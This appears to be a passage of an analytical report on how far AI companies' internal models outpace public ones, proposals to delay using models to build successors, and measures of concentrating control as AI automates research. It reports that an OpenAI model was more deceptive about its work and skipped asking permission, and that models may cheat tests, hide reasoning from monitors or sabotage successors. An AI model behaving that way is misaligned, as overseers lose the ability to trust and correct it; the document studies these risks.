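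| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public for Fable 5.2; approved cybersecurity and life-science organisations for Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic discloses a pause in general releases of new frontier models | No change for existing models |

The early June figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, and the 9 November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Access did not widen steadily between those dates. US government directives had led Anthropic to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). The public can therefore lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to who controls the company.

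The gap was wide again within about two weeks of the November release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem open for more than 150 years.

### Models that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI has also kept models internal for months before releasing them. Buck gives two examples in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the first and largest stage of its training, about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Much of the GPT-4 delay had an ordinary explanation, since OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment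 and further changes.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had been due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, and that it was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done and worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

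A company's staff can still use a model after the company cancels its release, so the decision may have widened the gap between the models available to OpenAI and those available to the public. But it is poor evidence that anyone was trying to keep the model for themselves, because OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away, and both faults Jain described would make the model risky for employees too.

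Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed those models could be released safely. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. They worried that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, learn to cheat, and that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it.

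OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so "many employees" could be a small fraction of the staff. The claim that the internal models are much stronger has better support because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is public.

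### Three measures of the gap

The simplest measure is calendar lag, the time between a model's first internal use and its release. Mythos Preview reached its first outside partners after 42 days, and the public got a model of the same class after 105 days. Mythos Preview itself has no public release date from which to calculate a lag, because Anthropic replaced it with a newer model.

The measured gap depends heavily on the starting date. Buck's seven months for GPT-4 run from the end of pretraining, while the 105 days for Mythos run from wide internal use and exclude the earlier period when researchers trained and reviewed the model. Comparing the two figures would therefore exaggerate how much faster releases had become.

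Leaving out models still waiting for release can also make the average lag look too short. Suppose a company has released five models after two months each and has held a sixth for eight months so far. The average lag is two months for the released models, but at least three with the sixth included. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra never enters the average of completed lags. An outsider who calculated only that average could see it stay constant while the company held back more and more of its best work.

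The second measure, benchmark difference, compares the scores of internal and public models on the same tests. Outsiders could make this comparison in April because Anthropic published results for a model it was not selling, which scored much higher than the public model, Claude Opus 4.6. The difference varies by subject. In cybersecurity, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8, then a public model, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 on most subjects, but about the same as Opus 4.8 where its safeguards took effect. An average over all subjects would mostly hide that drop.

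The third measure is the difference in what each group may do with a model. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that detect certain topics and pass the request to a weaker Opus model. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* quoted the company as saying that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

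That 5% includes the work that matters most for control of AI development. According to Anthropic, the classifiers apply to requests about building pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many computers, and AI chip design. The company said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack its safeguards. Its own staff could use Mythos 5 in their research, while members of the public who asked for help with the same work got an Opus model. The gap therefore remained open for AI research after 9 June, although calendar lag alone would suggest that it closed that day.

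The difference in permitted use could grow a lot even if the other two measures stayed the same. Mills reported a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them, for example in science or business software. Buck expected something similar and warned that outsiders learn less about a model when they can use it only through a finished product.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

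Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every d months, and the public is L months behind the company. The company's best model is then ahead of the public's by a factor of

2^(L ÷ d)

With a lag of three months and a doubling time of seven months, the factor is 2^(3/7), or 1.35. If the doubling time falls to four months with the same lag, the factor rises to 2^(3/4), or 1.68. The public is then further behind, even though the company has not held anything back for longer. To keep the factor at 1.35, the company would have to cut the lag to about 1.7 months.

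The seven-month figure is close to an estimate by METR, which measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length doubled about every seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. At that rate, a three-month lag gives a factor of 1.62, and the 105-day lag for Mythos gives 1.74. If the doubling time has since fallen to two months, a three-month lag would give 2.83.

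These factors measure task length, and a model that can do tasks 1.74 times as long doesn't necessarily give its owner 1.74 times as much power. The formula also assumes smooth progress, but the gap jumps when a company trains a much better model and shrinks when it releases one, so each factor is best treated as an average over several releases.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, makes the same point about calendar time and also expects the lag to grow. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that does not help a company build the next one, such as designing classifiers and interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, and training the model to make presentations. A company that expected to reach much more powerful AI soon would have less reason to care about revenue from its current models. It might also fear a public backlash if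 each release put more people out of work.

### What researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, and three of them thought it would depend on the company.

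Twelve participants mentioned that a release would help competitors. Ten mentioned limited compute, because chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One of them suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries. Six mentioned the risk that capabilities would spread. But ten participants thought companies would need the revenue and investor support from a release, and seven thought governments might intervene to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves.

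Half of 20 is only ten people. Even if the 20 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. They were not, since 182 researchers received invitations and some participants came through personal contacts. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, before Mythos. Field and colleagues report a higher figure in their summary, where 17 of all 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Someone could expect that trend without expecting companies to withhold every such model.

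Fable 5 was closest to the mixed answers, in which some participants described a company selling a restricted or weaker version of a model and keeping the full capabilities for itself. Anthropic released Fable 5 and collected the revenue, but blocked the public from using it for frontier AI development. A forecast with only "internal" and "public" as outcomes would have been hard to score.

Buck tried to estimate how far ahead insiders are in what they know. He judged that joining an AI company was as useful for making AI go well as having a crystal ball that showed what outsiders would know 2.5 months later, which was similar to the median view of the company employees he had asked. This figure estimates how useful inside information is, most of it about safety methods and how companies behave, so it should not be used in the formula as the lag between models.

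Buck thought employees no longer learned about new capabilities much earlier than everyone else, because competition made companies release models soon after finishing them. The sources in Mills's report suggest this had changed by November. Buck had expected this to happen if one company got far enough ahead to feel less pressure to release. Mills's sources, however, mostly described a safety problem.

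Buck's most useful estimate for internal concentration compares insiders with one another. He thought a technical employee probably closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected person like him and a company's chief executive. If the employee is 2.5 months ahead of Buck, and that is just over half the gap, the chief executive is up to five months ahead of Buck and up to 2.5 months ahead of the employee. The conversion into months is rough, but it shows that withholding information from employees could matter as much as withholding it from outsiders.

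### Who shares the lead inside the company

A developer may delay a release for ordinary reasons even if every employee has the new model. Caution is the clearest reason in the cases of Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, but the cost of serving customers may also have played a part. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, at $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens. By November the price had fallen to $8 and $40. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, but if Mythos Preview was expensive to run in April, it would have been harder to offer to everyone.

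Companies also fear that competitors will copy their models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. This is much easier once the stronger model is public. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their largest models private for this reason and sell cheaper models distilled from them.

A growing gap is therefore weak evidence that access is narrowing among insiders. If the gap has an 80% chance of growing at a company where access is narrowing and a 65% chance at other companies, the likelihood ratio is 1.23. A forecaster who had put the probability of narrowing access at 20% would raise it to 24%.

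Access to Mythos inside Anthropic seems to have been fairly wide. The 24-hour review came before "widespread internal use". Anthropic's examples of how staff used Mythos 5 include research on steering a model's behaviour and a small change to a coding tool by a product engineer, who would be an unlikely member of an elite silo like the one in AI 2027. eWeek reported that the company's scientists had also used Mythos 5 to speed up protein design about tenfold. The people who spoke to Mills described debates among employees about the unreleased models, which would be difficult if only a few executives knew what those models could do. However, some of those employees may know about a model without having permission to use it.

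Better evidence would come from facts about access itself:

- The share of staff who may use the strongest model, and how it changes from one model to the next. A fall from 80% to 5% would be concentration of access, whatever the motive.
- The time between the first use by anyone at the company and use by ordinary staff. For Mythos Preview the review added a day. A delay of several months would resemble the silo in AI 2027.
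- Tiers of access, such as a rule that only certain people may use the "helpful-only" version. Anthropic makes such a version, without safeguards, during training.
- Exemptions that let executives use a model without logging or monitoring, or approve their own access.

Anthropic has disclosed a little of this. It gave the date when wide internal use of Mythos Preview began. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists restricted computing clusters for the company's most sensitive models among the steps Anthropic announced in November. Neither disclosure specifies how many people have access or whether executives follow the same rules as everyone else.

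The restricted clusters show how hard it is to interpret this indicator. They concentrate access by reducing the number of people who can reach a model, but they also make the model harder to steal. The effect on control depends on who can grant access and whether anyone can check the chief executive's use. A small group of users with good logs could be better supervised than a large group without them.

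Outside evaluators could help answer these questions. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require them at frontier companies, with access like an employee's. They could then compare the internal models with the released ones. But if a company gives some people more access than ordinary employees, an evaluator with an ordinary employee's access would lack it too. To detect exemptions for executives, evaluators would need the access lists and logs, including those for the most senior people.

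### Two proposals for a waiting period

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, also proposes that companies wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it considerably (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

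As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts work on safety and security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

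Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and used its forecasting model to estimate the effects. A 60 to 90 day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day wait would delay full automation by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last figure is a slight underestimate. The estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the 60 to 90 day wait generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement.

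On 2 December, Patel proposed an amendment that would require a model to be in public use for at least 90 days before a company could use it to build a successor. Companies could still take time to develop safeguards, and the released version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could not use Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable was also available to the public.

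Patel's main argument is that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build the next generation of AI, because the safety problems it must solve before a release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. Mythos Preview is a difficult case for this argument because Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially all available measures, and held it back largely because of what attackers could do with it. A model can be too dangerous to release to strangers but reasonably safe for monitored employees to use. Patel would probably reply that monitors unable to catch a user building a weapon could not catch a model sabotaging its successor either. That is a fair point about monitoring, but misuse by attackers and sabotage by the model are still different risks.

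The two rules would also give outsiders different things to measure. Amodei's rule would require a company to wait at least 60 to 90 days after it finishes training a model before using that model to build a better one. Outsiders usually do not know when training finished, so they could not tell whether a company had complied unless the company or an inspector disclosed the date. Amodei would also require a risk assessment whenever a company begins using a new frontier model internally. That would create a record of when internal use began, but serious incidents are the only thing he explicitly asks companies to make public in that passage.

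Under Patel's rule, U must be at least 90 days after R, which is a public date. Outsiders could therefore work out the earliest lawful date for U, and would have three months to test the model before it could contribute to a successor. Neither rule limits the time between T and R. But under Patel's, each month a company held a model back would also delay its own research, so it would have a strong reason to keep the gap short.

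Mythos roughly illustrates how the two rules differ, if 24 February counts as the end of training and Fable 5 as the public release of the same class of model. Under Amodei's rule, Anthropic could have used Mythos Preview to develop better models from 25 April at the earliest, or from 25 May with the longer wait. That is 15 to 45 days before the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have had to wait until 7 September.

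A company could weaken Patel's rule by releasing a version so restricted that outsiders learned little from it. Patel accepts one such restriction, on frontier AI research, for fear that foreign competitors would use the model to catch up. Outsiders could not then directly test the ability that matters most for automating research. They also would not learn from either rule how many employees could use the full version, or whether executives used it without supervision.

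Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Once its own 14-day wait ends, the company can use a new model to develop better ones, even if the public still has no access to it. Patel's rule would prohibit that use until 90 days after the model's release.

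## Staff numbers and compute as AI takes over research

Amodei and Patel both want to slow the use of AI models to build their successors, but by autumn 2026 AI was already doing much of that work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Forethought expects control to narrow most once AI replaces researchers, because leaders then no longer need the researchers' cooperation. Companies already track how many researchers they employ and what they use their compute for, and either might show this happening. But staff numbers could keep rising until very late, and even exact compute figures would not show who decides how to use it.

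### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about AI research automation at a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

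Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

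Outsiders could not have made this estimate from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models were consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR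 treated these estimates as very loose evidence. Without human help, AI was not yet producing major advances in the core work of training models, but researchers saw "signs of life" there.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how a twelvefold gain in personal speed and a doubling of progress could both be true. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, so if training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double total progress. For example, if training compute used to supply a third of progress and algorithms two-thirds, algorithms must now supply 2 − 1/3, or 5/3, of the old total, which is 2.5 times their old contribution.

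Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where their labour and experiment compute matter equally,

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The estimate is very uncertain, but it implies AI may already do far more for each researcher than the doubling suggests.

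If AI does multiply research labour by ten, a tenth of Anthropic's researchers could now do as much as all of them could without AI. A mass resignation like the one OpenAI's employees threatened in 2023 might then slow the company badly without stopping it. For work to continue, the remaining tenth would have to include experts in every part of it that AI cannot yet do, and competitors would pull ahead. So the staff would still have a lot of leverage, but less than OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

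Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep other developers from using confidential details to speed up their own work. The redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

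METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. For anyone interested in who controls the company, this was the most regrettable omission, because the check would have given outsiders a confirmed fact about how Anthropic's leaders allocate compute, which is very rare. Dropping it is weak evidence of concentrated control, since a company with widely shared control might also want to keep the split secret from competitors.

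### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In Cotra's summary, the company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, caused the speedup.

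Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra had already concluded from METR's assessment that the company was past the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

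The threshold depends on how fast progress is and what is causing it, so Anthropic could meet it with thirty influential researchers or with thousands. The statement is mainly a reason to expect control to narrow later, because a company that expects AI to double its rate of progress is closer to replacing its researchers than one that does not.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

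By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, was giving AI more of the credit for their progress. Radar Digital reported in *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* that Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that AI agents controlled part of the company's computing budget and chose and ran experiments for the next Gemini model. However, Kavukcuoglu said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

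AI can contribute a lot to research without visibly speeding up progress. If ideas get harder to find, as Cotra assumes, a company needs more research labour each year to keep up its rate of progress, and AI could supply that labour. The two explanations of why Gemini improved are harder to reconcile, since its developer emphasised compute and organisation in October and self-improvement in November. Kavukcuoglu may have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean any use of AI in building AI.

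The 88% figure measures the share of code changes that need a human, not the number of people involved. If a company makes 10,000 code changes a day and 8,800 of them need a human, it could have 2,200 engineers who each steer four changes or 88 engineers who each steer a hundred. The share is the same in both cases, but in the second the company depends on one twenty-fifth as many people.

Outsiders also cannot compare DeepMind's measure directly with Anthropic's figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development. This means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Under DeepMind's definition, all of this would probably count as work that a human steered.

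| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | About twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks | Steady, with no significant speed-up |
| Work done by AI | Collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development; leads 26% | Writes most production code |
| Work done by people | Supervising and approving even where AI leads | Steering or contributing to about 88% of code changes |
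| Compute that agents control | Unknown | Part of the total; the company has not disclosed how much |
| Source of the estimate of progress | METR, using Anthropic's data | The company itself |

The companies may really differ, or DeepMind may have measured something less sensitive to acceleration. Neither company's figures show how many people could stop the work by refusing to take part.

### Three measures of automation

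In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people who face few checks. Three of the metrics use information that companies mostly already have.

| Measure | What a company would count | Expected effect of automation | Other causes of the same change |
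|---|---|---|---|
| Research headcount | Researchers by team and seniority, and how widely their performance varies | Fewer researchers, eventually; a wider gap between the best and the rest | Funding cycles, the job market, changes of strategy |
| Distribution of compute | Computation for training, experiments, evaluation, internal use of AI and service to customers | A shift towards internal use | More efficient methods, market conditions, investors' demands |
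| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of research spending | A rising percentage | Larger training runs, changes in compute prices, waste |

The first measure excludes business, legal and marketing staff, and people who build products with existing models. This matters because a company can hire hundreds of salespeople while its research team shrinks.

The formula for the third is

capital share = (compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending) × 100

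where the total includes labour, compute and everything else. The figures below are invented, but they show how the percentage behaves.

| Situation | Compute | Labour | Other | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Starting point | $6 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | 60% |
| B. After A, agents take on more work and the company also hires | $14 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | 70% |
| C. After A, compute prices rise by half and nothing else changes | $9 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | 69% |
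| D. After B, the company cuts research pay by nine-tenths | $14 billion | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 85% |

An outsider who saw the capital share rise by about ten points could not tell B from C, although C involved no automation. A bigger training run could also cause such a rise. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with the distribution of compute, which would help distinguish spending on training from spending on AI agents.

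The share also becomes less sensitive to staff cuts as a company grows. In D, losing nearly all the researchers raises the share by 15 points. If the company had been spending $60 billion on compute instead of $14 billion, the same cut would have raised it only from 91% to 96%. The loss of the researchers, which is the most important change for internal concentration, would then be hard to distinguish from a normal year's growth in computing costs.

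### Why headcount moves late

A falling number of researchers may be a late sign that a company needs fewer people. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive. Headcount could stay high or even rise as long as some essential activity, such as setting the direction of research, still depends on people.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work. Writing code and running experiments take 95 of them, and choosing the question and judging the results take the other five. If AI takes over the 95 hours, a researcher can complete twenty projects in the time one used to take. A company with enough compute and enough good questions would want more researchers and would pay them more. Once AI can also do the last five hours, the company no longer needs the researcher.

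Control could narrow well before that point, even during a hiring boom. A company might have 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom have skills it needs for a major training run. If AI acquires most of those skills and the company hires 300 people to supervise agents, research headcount rises by 30%. But the company could carry on without the new hires, however good they are, and the number of people who can do something essential that AI cannot may have fallen from 200 to 15.

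The evidence from Anthropic fits the growth stage of this account. One researcher METR interviewed ranked hiring above AI as a cause of the acceleration, and Cotra's calculation assumes that the human workforce kept growing at about its old rate. Such growth is very weak evidence about whether control is concentrating. If research headcount has an 85% chance of rising at a company where control is concentrating and a 90% chance elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is 0.94, and seeing headcount rise lowers a 20% estimate that control is concentrating only to 19%.

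Staff cuts are just as hard to interpret. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that its workforce fell 4% in a year, from 190,234 employees at the end of 2022 to 182,502 at the end of 2023. It had announced 12,000 layoffs in January 2023, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, blamed on having hired for a different economic climate. AI agents could do very little research at the time. The figures also cover all of Alphabet, from advertising sales to self-driving cars, so they would barely change if DeepMind lost half its researchers.

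Those totals do not reflect a much more relevant change in the same year. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The merger put one person in charge of two research organisations that previously had separate leaders, and outsiders could read about it the same day.

In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the new team working on its most advanced models. Axios reported a memo in which Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. Many managers say this when they cut jobs, and Meta's AI division had grown quickly and had overlapping teams. Still, reducing the number of people who take part in decisions is close to the definition of internal concentration, and Meta did it without waiting for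 AI to do the work of the people it cut. The stated reason and the choice of whom to spare are better evidence of concentration than the number of jobs cut.

Headcount would be a better indicator if companies broke it down by team, as Chan and colleagues recommend. A fall from 150 people to 20 in the group that trains the largest models would be much more worrying than the same loss spread across the company. Outsiders can gather some staffing data from sites such as LinkedIn, but OpenAI and Anthropic give many technical employees the same title, "member of technical staff". Counting profiles can therefore show roughly how fast a company is growing, but usually not who knows how to run its most important systems.

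### Who decides how to use the compute

Chan and colleagues note that outsiders can use a company's spending to estimate how it divides its compute. They cite Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, who estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Only a minority of the research spending went into the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest supported experiments and other research.

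The estimate is a useful baseline, but it is two years old and predates the large-scale use of AI agents in research. It is also too broad, since an experiment would count as research and development whether a human or an agent designed it. To detect automation, outsiders would need to know how much compute the company uses to run models for its own staff.

Chan and colleagues suggest comparing that internal use with the compute that serves customers, because ordinary growth should increase both. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute on internal agents and 40 on customers in one year, then 40 and 80 in the next. The ratio of internal to external use has doubled, from 0.25 to 0.5, which suggests that AI is doing more of the company's own work. Total use has also more than doubled, but business growth alone could explain that.

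The ratio can rise for other reasons. If a company pauses its releases, as Anthropic did in November, customers may use less compute than they otherwise would, while staff keep using the newest model. A shortage of chips could raise or lower the ratio, depending on whether management favours research or revenue.

The figures companies announce mostly cover how much compute they plan to buy. OpenAI's commitment to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services shows that it expects to use an enormous amount, but not which teams will get it. Anthropic came closer to explaining an allocation in its S-1, where it said it had passed over some products to save compute for research and safety. But this describes only a choice between broad categories, not how many people made the decision or who could have reversed it.

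On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as one person would work in 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

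The comparison is crude, because agents duplicate one another's efforts and work at different speeds from people. But to get that many hours of work from mathematicians, a leader would have had to recruit hundreds of them for a year and persuade them that the project was worthwhile. Any of them could have left, or told others what they were doing. The agents needed instructions and an allocation of compute. Nobody could have supervised 10,000 agents individually, so the number of people directing them could be very small.

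Mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A computer checked the proof, so OpenAI did not need a large group of experts to decide whether the agents had succeeded. Improvements to an AI model are harder to verify, because a promising result in a small experiment may disappear in a large one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to discover a new training technique as good as one recently devised by human researchers. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A small group directing thousands of agents would therefore probably still need other researchers to choose good ideas and recognise failures.

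Managing many agents at once may become ordinary. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, has described a series of steps by which organisations adopt AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote his view that Anthropic is on the third step and "pushing toward 4". At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, Claude starts most of them, and people intervene only when something unusual happens.

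This makes the allocation of compute more important, because a person's share of it increasingly determines how much research that person can command. An outsider with the right data could measure how widely a company spreads that power. Economists use the sum of squared market shares, known as the Herfindahl index, to measure how concentrated a market is. The same calculation works for compute budgets inside a company:

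effective number of people = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is the share of research compute that one person controls. If 100 researchers control 1% each, the effective number is 100. If ten of them control 9% each and the other ninety split the remaining 10% equally, the effective number falls to about 12. This can happen without any change in headcount, total compute or the capital share.

No AI developer is known to publish such figures. The closest outsiders have come to seeing them is through the dispute over OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of compute to its Superalignment team. Chan and colleagues suggest compute budgets as one way to compare researchers' performance, so a company that adopted their headcount metric might already have most of the data.

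At Google DeepMind, part of the compute is now allocated to agents. If the agents decide which experiments to run, a person who used to make those decisions may have lost that role. To track control, observers would then need to know who sets the agents' goals and budget. This could be a large committee or one research director, and Kavukcuoglu's remarks do not show which. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies keep lists of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a training run. To help track control, those lists should also name the people who can change them. Even then, a list might not match practice, because staff could grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them.

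### What employees still understand

Staff can refuse to carry out a decision only if they know what it is. A researcher who directs a hundred agents without reading their work may not notice that a training run has a purpose the leadership has not disclosed. Such researchers still count towards headcount, and their approvals still count as human involvement in figures like DeepMind's 88%.

Bodkin and colleagues collected several signs that this understanding is weakening. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that colleagues were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of model-driven research, adding "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they had no idea why. These remarks come from inside the two companies where losing this understanding would matter most. However, they are individual remarks, probably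 chosen because they were striking, and people have always relied on code they did not write.

Both companies have begun to publish figures on automation. Anthropic reports on productivity, the part AI plays in development, the resources it uses, and its ability to oversee and interrupt AI agents. OpenAI reports on productivity, the speed of experiments, the use of coding agents by researchers and by type of task, how often agents succeed, and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company had proposed a level at which any of these figures would trigger limits, and that none of the figures measures whether staff understand the work. The rate of intervention comes closest, but someone who doesn't know what a program is supposed to do may still intervene when it crashes.

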